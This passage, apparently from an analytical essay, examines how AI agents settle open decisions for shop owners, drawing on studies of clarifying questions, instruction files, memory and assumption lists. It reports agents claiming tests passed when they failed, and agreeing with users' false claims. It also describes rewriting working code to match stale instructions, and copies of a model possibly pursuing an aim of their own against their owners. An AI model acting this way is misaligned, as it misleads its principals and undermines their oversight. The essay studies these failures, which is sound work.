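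Claude Code does ask. On the most complex tasks it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its stops in a sample of 500,000 turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% |
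| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

The 13 per cent is a share of stops, so it doesn't show how many vague requests led to a question. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data can't show how many open decisions Claude settled without stopping.

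The 35 per cent is encouraging because these stops let the user decide, but the agent still chooses which options the user sees. If both shops' copies offer 30 or 45 days, the owner who wants 15 has to reject both options, and she might pick 30 instead if she is busy. The model's default would then influence her choice even though the agent asked. An open question, such as "How long should customers have to return a coat?", avoids this problem but takes more effort to answer.

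Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse service. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These users know the tool unusually well, and many may have learned to give better instructions.

### The cost of many questions

Counting an agent's questions gives a useful one the same weight as a pointless one. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) instead give each question a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. An AI judge sets the additional penalties. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators who saw a difference judged the one with the higher total penalty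 more tiring in 75 per cent of cases.

The study tested eight models in customer service and shopping, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. A limit of three questions cut the cost by 36 per cent and kept 80 per cent of the improvement from unlimited questions. A limit of one cut the cost by 73 per cent but kept only 49 per cent of the improvement. The models that asked the most useful questions did best with a limit of two or three, and the others with a limit of one.

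Newer models ask much better questions. In telephone and internet support, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Across all tasks, Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much for each unit of the user's attention as any other model. Owners with the best current agents should therefore allow more questions than the 2025 results suggest.

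Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the decision rule, which let an agent ask only when its estimate of the information gained exceeded a threshold set for the burden of asking. The rule did not reduce the burden on users, and it slightly lowered the agents' scores. It can still be right in principle, but the models' estimates of how much an answer would help were apparently too poor for it to work.

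Another version of the agent checked each question against a record of what the user had said earlier in the session. This reduced the cost by a further 13 per cent with little loss in performance. In the shopping tasks, however, the agent sometimes mistook the options on a product page for the user's preferences and dropped a necessary question. The coat shops' copies could make the same mistake with an old figure in the settings.

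The cost of asking also grows with the amount of work. The illustrative long task had 80 open decisions, so asking about each one separately, at €20 a question, would cost the owner €1,600. Combining the questions in one message would reduce interruptions, but *LHAW*'s judge most often found fault with messages of that kind. If the owner runs ten agents, she has to fit all their questions into the same hours, and each interruption may cost her more. At €50 per interruption, even the question about the return period with the poor sign, worth €45, is no longer worth asking.

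A loyal agent that follows the rule will therefore settle more decisions by default as its principal hands over more work. This supports part of the argument's last step, since greater autonomy can increase the influence of shared defaults. Each copy stops asking to save its principal's time, so the effect doesn't require the copies to have any aim of their own.

### Choices the agent does not notice

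The rule applies only to choices that an agent recognises as choices. A copy filling in a form for the returns page may write "30 days" just as it writes the shop's address, without estimating how far from 30 the owner's preferred number might be. It then sees nothing to ask about, even if asking would barely interrupt the owner.

Agents still miss unstated requirements in recent tests. In the shopping tasks of Zhang and colleagues, the simulated customer had an average of about seven requirements that the first request left out. Agents that could ask unlimited questions learned only 31 per cent of them on average. This average includes several older models, and the simulated customers volunteered nothing. Real customers often volunteer more, but they too can leave out a requirement because they assume it is obvious.

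The decisions an agent doesn't ask about also tend to be the ones where the model's training makes a single answer seem natural, and other copies of the model are likely to overlook them too. So clarification may remove many shared defaults but leave the strongest ones in place at both shops. An owner can change those only if she raises the matter herself or finds the choice afterwards.

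## Telling agents more, recording their choices and varying them

An owner who doesn't want to answer questions during the work can write fuller instructions beforehand or let the agent learn from her past choices. Afterwards, she can check what the agent assumed, which helps most if it chose options she can still undo. Rival owners could also make their agents less alike by using different models, though this wouldn't help any agent learn what its owner wants.

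### Fuller written instructions

The owner can write "Customers have 15 days to return a coat" in a few seconds, and the copy then no longer has to weigh an old email against its default. Knowing which sentences to write is harder, since she may not think of the decisions where the model's default will be wrong.

People who use AI a lot already write more for it than for a person. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals with long experience of AI tools to describe a project lasting several months, such as a home renovation or a script-writing assistant. Each had 20 minutes to write a version for an AI and another 20 to write one for a new human colleague. The versions for an AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for a colleague.

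Much of the additional text controlled how the AI would work. All 16 participants specified its output in detail, for example with a template. Eight listed the sources it should use, and many told it when to stop and report. When they wrote for a colleague, they described the goal and left more of the decisions to that person. One engineer feared that an AI told only to "use a database" would default to Postgres, which is powerful but would be very hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to see that the project needed something simpler.

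No agent carried out any of these projects, so the study shows what people think an AI needs, not what improves its work. The participants also had time set aside for writing, whereas most prompts in the codebase that *Codified Context* describes had 100 words or fewer. Length is a poor measure of how much an instruction settles, because an owner could add 171 words about the format of a weekly report and still not specify the return period.

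Huang and colleagues recommend stating the constraints first (which data the agent may use, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval) and then the required result. They haven't tested this advice, but they found that agents seldom ask about missing constraints, so an owner can't rely on the agent to remind her.

More detailed instructions correct a shared guess on every matter they cover. If the agent obeys, they also override a shared aim on those matters, but that aim can still affect whatever the instructions leave open.

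### Standing instruction files

Programmers often keep an instruction file in a project to avoid repeating themselves. The agent's software loads the file at the start of every session. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, 74.4 per cent of projects have rules about code conventions, 72.6 per cent about building and delivering the software, and 67.3 per cent about how agents should work.

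*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that such files hardly affect whether an agent completes its task. The study ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers improved success by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19 per cent. Model-written files lowered success by 2 per cent, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23 per cent.

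*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks with no context file, with the full file, or with documents they could choose to consult. In each condition, between 53 and 59 per cent of runs succeeded. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents lacked skill rather than information about the project.

But both studies counted a run as successful if the code passed a set of tests, so somebody had already defined success. We can learn little from them about how agents choose between several acceptable results, and the files have a large effect on those choices. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file named it and less than 0.01 times when it did not.

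Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested how strongly an instruction file influences such choices. They built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another, such as Python's print command instead of the code's logging system for progress messages. They tested each of 16 kinds of conflict both ways, swapping the conventions between file and code, so that a model's general preference for one convention would not favour either the file or the code. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices.

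The agents used logging or print according to what the file specified, which is evidence against a shared aim, at least on these matters. The two exceptions were how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of those choices, perhaps because training had given it a firm preference for safer methods. The result may not carry over to refunds, though, because few people would expect a model to have goals of its own about print commands.

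The same obedience is a problem when the file is out of date, because the owner's old instruction overrides her current practice. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the stale file, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu corrected this by adding one sentence to the user's own settings, telling the agent to give existing code priority over the documentation and to report inconsistencies. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent.

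Agents follow files less reliably in real projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 instructions against changes agents had made under them. Agents followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3 per cent. These figures are rough, because the median instruction applied to only three changes and, in a sample of the researchers' automatic checks, about three in ten did not test what the instruction required. But the split suggests that an owner who confirms that her agent obeys a few rules learns little about whether it obeys the others.

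*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that adherence also declines as an agent writes more code within a session, but that file length had no detectable effect between 25 and 500 lines. Software that checks the rules while the agent works can help. In tests of one such system, *ZORO* (2026), agents followed 87 per cent of rules about the working process, compared with 35 per cent without it, and 75 per cent of rules about code, compared with 59 per cent. In some of the remaining failures, agents followed the wording of a rule but missed its purpose.

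Agents seem especially unlikely to follow instructions to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects with policies about AI contributions. When the prompt quoted a rule that contributors must disclose their use of AI, up to 77 per cent of runs complied. When a project's rules required the agent to refuse the work, no agent did so unaided. Even when the prompt quoted the prohibition word for word, only GPT-5.5 refused, in at most 10 per cent of runs.

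Agents from several companies tended to finish the job, and this is a better candidate for a shared disposition than anything in the tests of coding conventions. It is not clearly disloyal, since the user had asked for the contribution and the prohibition came from the project. But an owner who writes "don't change any prices in a cold snap" should probably check that the agent complied.

### Memory of past choices

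An agent with a memory can learn an owner's wishes from what she has decided before. Each past choice is another sign, and the errors in several signs partly cancel out. If *n* signs each have independent noise of 30 days, the variance of the noise in their average is 900/*n*, and the weight on the owner's own wishes becomes

w = 100 ÷ (100 + 900/*n*) = *n* ÷ (*n* + 9)

With one poor sign, w is 0.1 and the copies choose 28.5 and 32 days, as before. With nine, w is 0.5 and they choose 22.5 and 40. With 36, w is 0.8, so 36 offhand remarks count as much as the one policy the owner wrote herself. This holds only if the errors are independent. If an earlier copy set 28.5 days and that figure appears in ten places in the shop's files, it still counts as at most one sign.

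An agent also has to use what it remembers. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of simulated users. For each preference, they asked the system about it directly, for instance whether the user had seasonal allergies, and separately gave the system a task where the preference mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as planning a spring picnic. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they could recall, and they did worst on preferences about health and therapy.

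Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99 per cent of the preferences that users had stated outright but only 49 per cent of those they had mentioned in passing. An owner's complaint in the middle of an email about something else would be a passing mention.

Suppose a copy has the good sign but acts on it in only two thirds of its decisions and falls back on 30 days in the rest. Its choices will average 22 days for the cheap shop and about 41 for the expensive one, instead of 18 and 46. The effective weight on the owner's wishes is 0.53, instead of the 0.8 that the copy's memory would justify.

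Corrections from users work somewhat better if the software turns them into rules. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took real cases in which users had corrected coding agents, and tested whether six models followed the same preferences in later tasks.

| What the agent had | Preferences it met |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user's preferences | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
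| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Rules with a stated scope, and checks during the work | 70.1% |

The first row shows how often the models' own behaviour happened to suit the user. It probably understates how good defaults usually are, because the test included only preferences that some user had already needed to correct. The test is also small, with 29 checks in 19 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues designed the system that did best. Some of the remaining failures occurred after the agent had repeated the rule in its own plan. In others, the agent recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

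Memory can also mislead an agent. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that let an old preference override stronger evidence, applied one person's preference to other people, or kept using a preference after the user had changed it. *HabitusMem* (2026) therefore treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user, and records how credible each preference is, where it applies and whether the user has withdrawn it. In the formula, a more credible sign has less noise, so an agent with such a memory could give each sign roughly the right weight.

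Memory mainly corrects shared guesses. It can also help reveal a shared aim, because a copy with good evidence of what its owner wants has less reason to follow the model's default. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests agents' memory for how users like to interact, includes runs without memory, in which the choices reflect the model's default tendencies. Researchers could likewise test the shops' copies with and without memory. If the copies favoured customers by ten days without memory and by nine with a full record of what each owner wanted, mistaken guesses about the owners' wishes would be a poor explanation for the favouritism.

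### Lists of assumptions

An agent can also settle the open decisions itself, list them when it finishes and let the owner object. Asking about all 80 decisions in the illustrative task would cost €1,600 in interruptions. The owner could instead read the list whenever it suits them, which would take 40 minutes at half a minute per decision.

The list has to be complete and correct. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies agents' behaviour on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that flag their assumptions from agents that treat unsupported information as established. Agents from different companies vary a great deal in this. In Xu and Wu's runs without the additional sentence, Claude Code mentioned a conflict between file and code in 79 of 80 final replies, and Codex in 2 of 80. When the sentence was added to tell them to report conflicts, both agents did so in all 160 runs, so a simple instruction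 may be enough to get a list.

Asking an agent to list its choices isn't enough to get a complete list. Each project had four or five conflicts, but the researchers recorded only whether a reply named at least one. These conflicts were also visible in the files. An agent can't list a choice it never noticed making, so its list is likely to omit the same defaults it fails to ask about.

Agents' accounts of their work can also be wrong. In *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of the 32 reviews in one set reported that a coding agent had made inaccurate, exaggerated or poorly supported claims, such as saying that tests had passed when they had failed. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested whether agents tell a user when the project's documentation contradicts the user's claim. Over six replies, Claude Code always did so, while Codex went along with the claim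 every time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a reviewer can't reassess a choice from an entry that gives only the outcome, such as "selected tool A". The entry also has to show the agent's alternatives, its constraints and what it knew at the time. At the shops, "30 days; considered 14 and 60; found no policy in the files" would show the owner that the figure is a guess. It would also keep next winter's copy of the agent from mistaking the figure for her own policy.

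The evidence comes from user studies of single sessions, so it is unclear whether people would read such lists month after month. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* describes a programming tool that keeps design decisions in a "Decision Bank", which the user can edit. Participants liked the bank more than any other feature, but only three edited a decision during the study. Five found Claude Code's chat history harder to understand. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also wanted to see which other paths a web-browsing agent could have taken. People who know that researchers are watching may read more carefully than a shop owner reading her fortieth list.

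An owner who reads the list can correct a choice whether it came from a guess or an aim. Lists could also help to tell guesses from aims. Rival owners are unlikely to show each other their lists, but a researcher or competition authority with lists from both shops could check whether the copies lean the same way across many decisions.

### Reversible choices and blanks

A list of the agent's choices is more useful to the owner if those choices are easy to undo. If a customer returns a worn coat, for example, the agent could issue a credit note, because the shop can later exchange it for a refund but can't easily get a refund back. The agent could also leave an item blank, which, like a penalty default, would force the owner to choose.

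These measures have opposite effects on how alike the shops become. If both copies pick the most reversible option, both shops issue credit notes, and the expensive shop may offend the regular customers it depends on. If both copies instead leave the return period blank, they behave identically, but the shops end up different because one owner fills in 15 and the other 50.

There is little direct evidence about either measure, but it suggests that agents won't adopt them on their own. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports that agents tend to act on vague instructions and hardly become more careful when a mistake could do more damage. The software around the model also affects how often it asks. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked the user a question in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's harness but in only 10.5 per cent in another, OpenCode. In OpenCode it tended to stop after a dry run,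 a rehearsal that changes nothing, without asking anything, which doesn't help an owner who thinks the job is done and doesn't know that a choice was left open.

Building the blank into the shop's software would be safer. For instance, the returns page could be kept offline until the owner enters a return period, so the agent couldn't make that decision, whatever its aims. If the agent chooses which items to leave blank, a copy with an aim of its own could fill in the ones that matter to that aim. Blanks also delay the work, and filling in 80 of them is about as much work for the owner as answering 80 questions.

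### Different models and random choices

If the shops used different models, their agents' mistakes would be less alike, but neither agent would know more about its owner. Suppose the cheap shop's model starts from 30 days, has only the poor sign, and chooses 28.5 days for an owner who wants 15. If the expensive shop switches to a model that starts from 40 days, the two errors no longer have the same source, but the cheap shop's period is still 13.5 days too long.

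Other people may still benefit when shops use different models. Customers are less likely to meet the same bad policy everywhere, and a supplier who wants to rehearse a negotiation must first find out which model the shop uses. But an owner usually can't see which model her rival uses, and she would be worse off herself if she had to choose a worse model for the sake of variety.

Agents could also choose at random. If two owners would each be equally happy with 28, 30 or 32 days, two copies of an agent that each pick one of these at random will agree a third of the time instead of always, and neither owner will be worse off. If an owner does care which number is chosen, random variation hurts her. A standard deviation of 5 days adds 25 to the expected squared error, or €12.50 over the winter at the earlier rate of €0.50 per squared day. In sealed bidding, however, randomness helps the owner,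 because a rival who can't predict her bid can't aim to beat it by a dollar.

Different models may agree anyway, as they did in their errors about contracts. Khatri found a correlation of 0.75 between Claude Code's and Codex's success rates on the same tasks, so the two mostly found the same tasks hard. Not all such agreement is a problem. In Xu and Wu's test, both companies' agents sided with the principal's instruction file on 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. It is more worrying that all four agents failed to refuse prohibited contributions, because an owner couldn't have avoided this by switching between them.

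Variety does more for loyalty when one owner uses it among her own agents. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026), a model from a second company reviewed a coding agent's work and found something material in 8 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 19 to 64 per cent. Such a reviewer can catch careless mistakes, but it has no more information than the first agent about what the owner wants.

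If rival shops used different models, their agents would no longer share an aim, as copies of one model do. But each agent might then have a different aim of its own, and neither owner would be better served.

### The six decisions at the coat shops

The table shows which of the six open decisions each measure would return to the owners if both had traded for several winters and kept their records.

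| Open decision | Fuller order | Memory of past winters | List of assumptions | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to return a coat | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she reads it before sales start | Yes |
| Return postage | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she reads it before sales start | Yes |
| Late or worn coats | Common cases only | Partly, from past refunds | For later customers only | No, customers are waiting |
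| Following the other shop's prices | Limits only, such as a lowest price | Partly, from past responses | For later changes only | No, prices change too often |
| Timing and size of markdowns | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the first markdown | Yes |
| Prices in a cold snap | Yes, if she thinks of it | Only if it has happened before | Yes, until the cold snap | Yes |

Using different models or making choices at random restores none of the six. Making choices reversible doesn't restore any by itself either, but it gives the owner more time to use the list.

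The cheap shop's owner could settle most of these matters in fewer than 25 words: "15 days, customer pays postage, no refunds for worn coats, never sell below cost, markdowns from 1 February, no cold-snap increases." But she can write this only if she knows which questions to answer. She could learn them from a list of the choices her agent made in the first winter, then put her answers in its instructions for the second.

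Coats returned late or worn would still be difficult. The owner's instructions can't cover every case, such as a missing button, and customers won't wait for her to decide. Leniency in many small cases could still add up, whether the agent had an aim of its own or had guessed wrong about what she wanted. The owner could compare the season's refunds with those of earlier winters and, if they were too high, tell the agent to be stricter. If the agent had only guessed wrong, refunds should then fall in the cases her instructions don't mention as well as in those they do.
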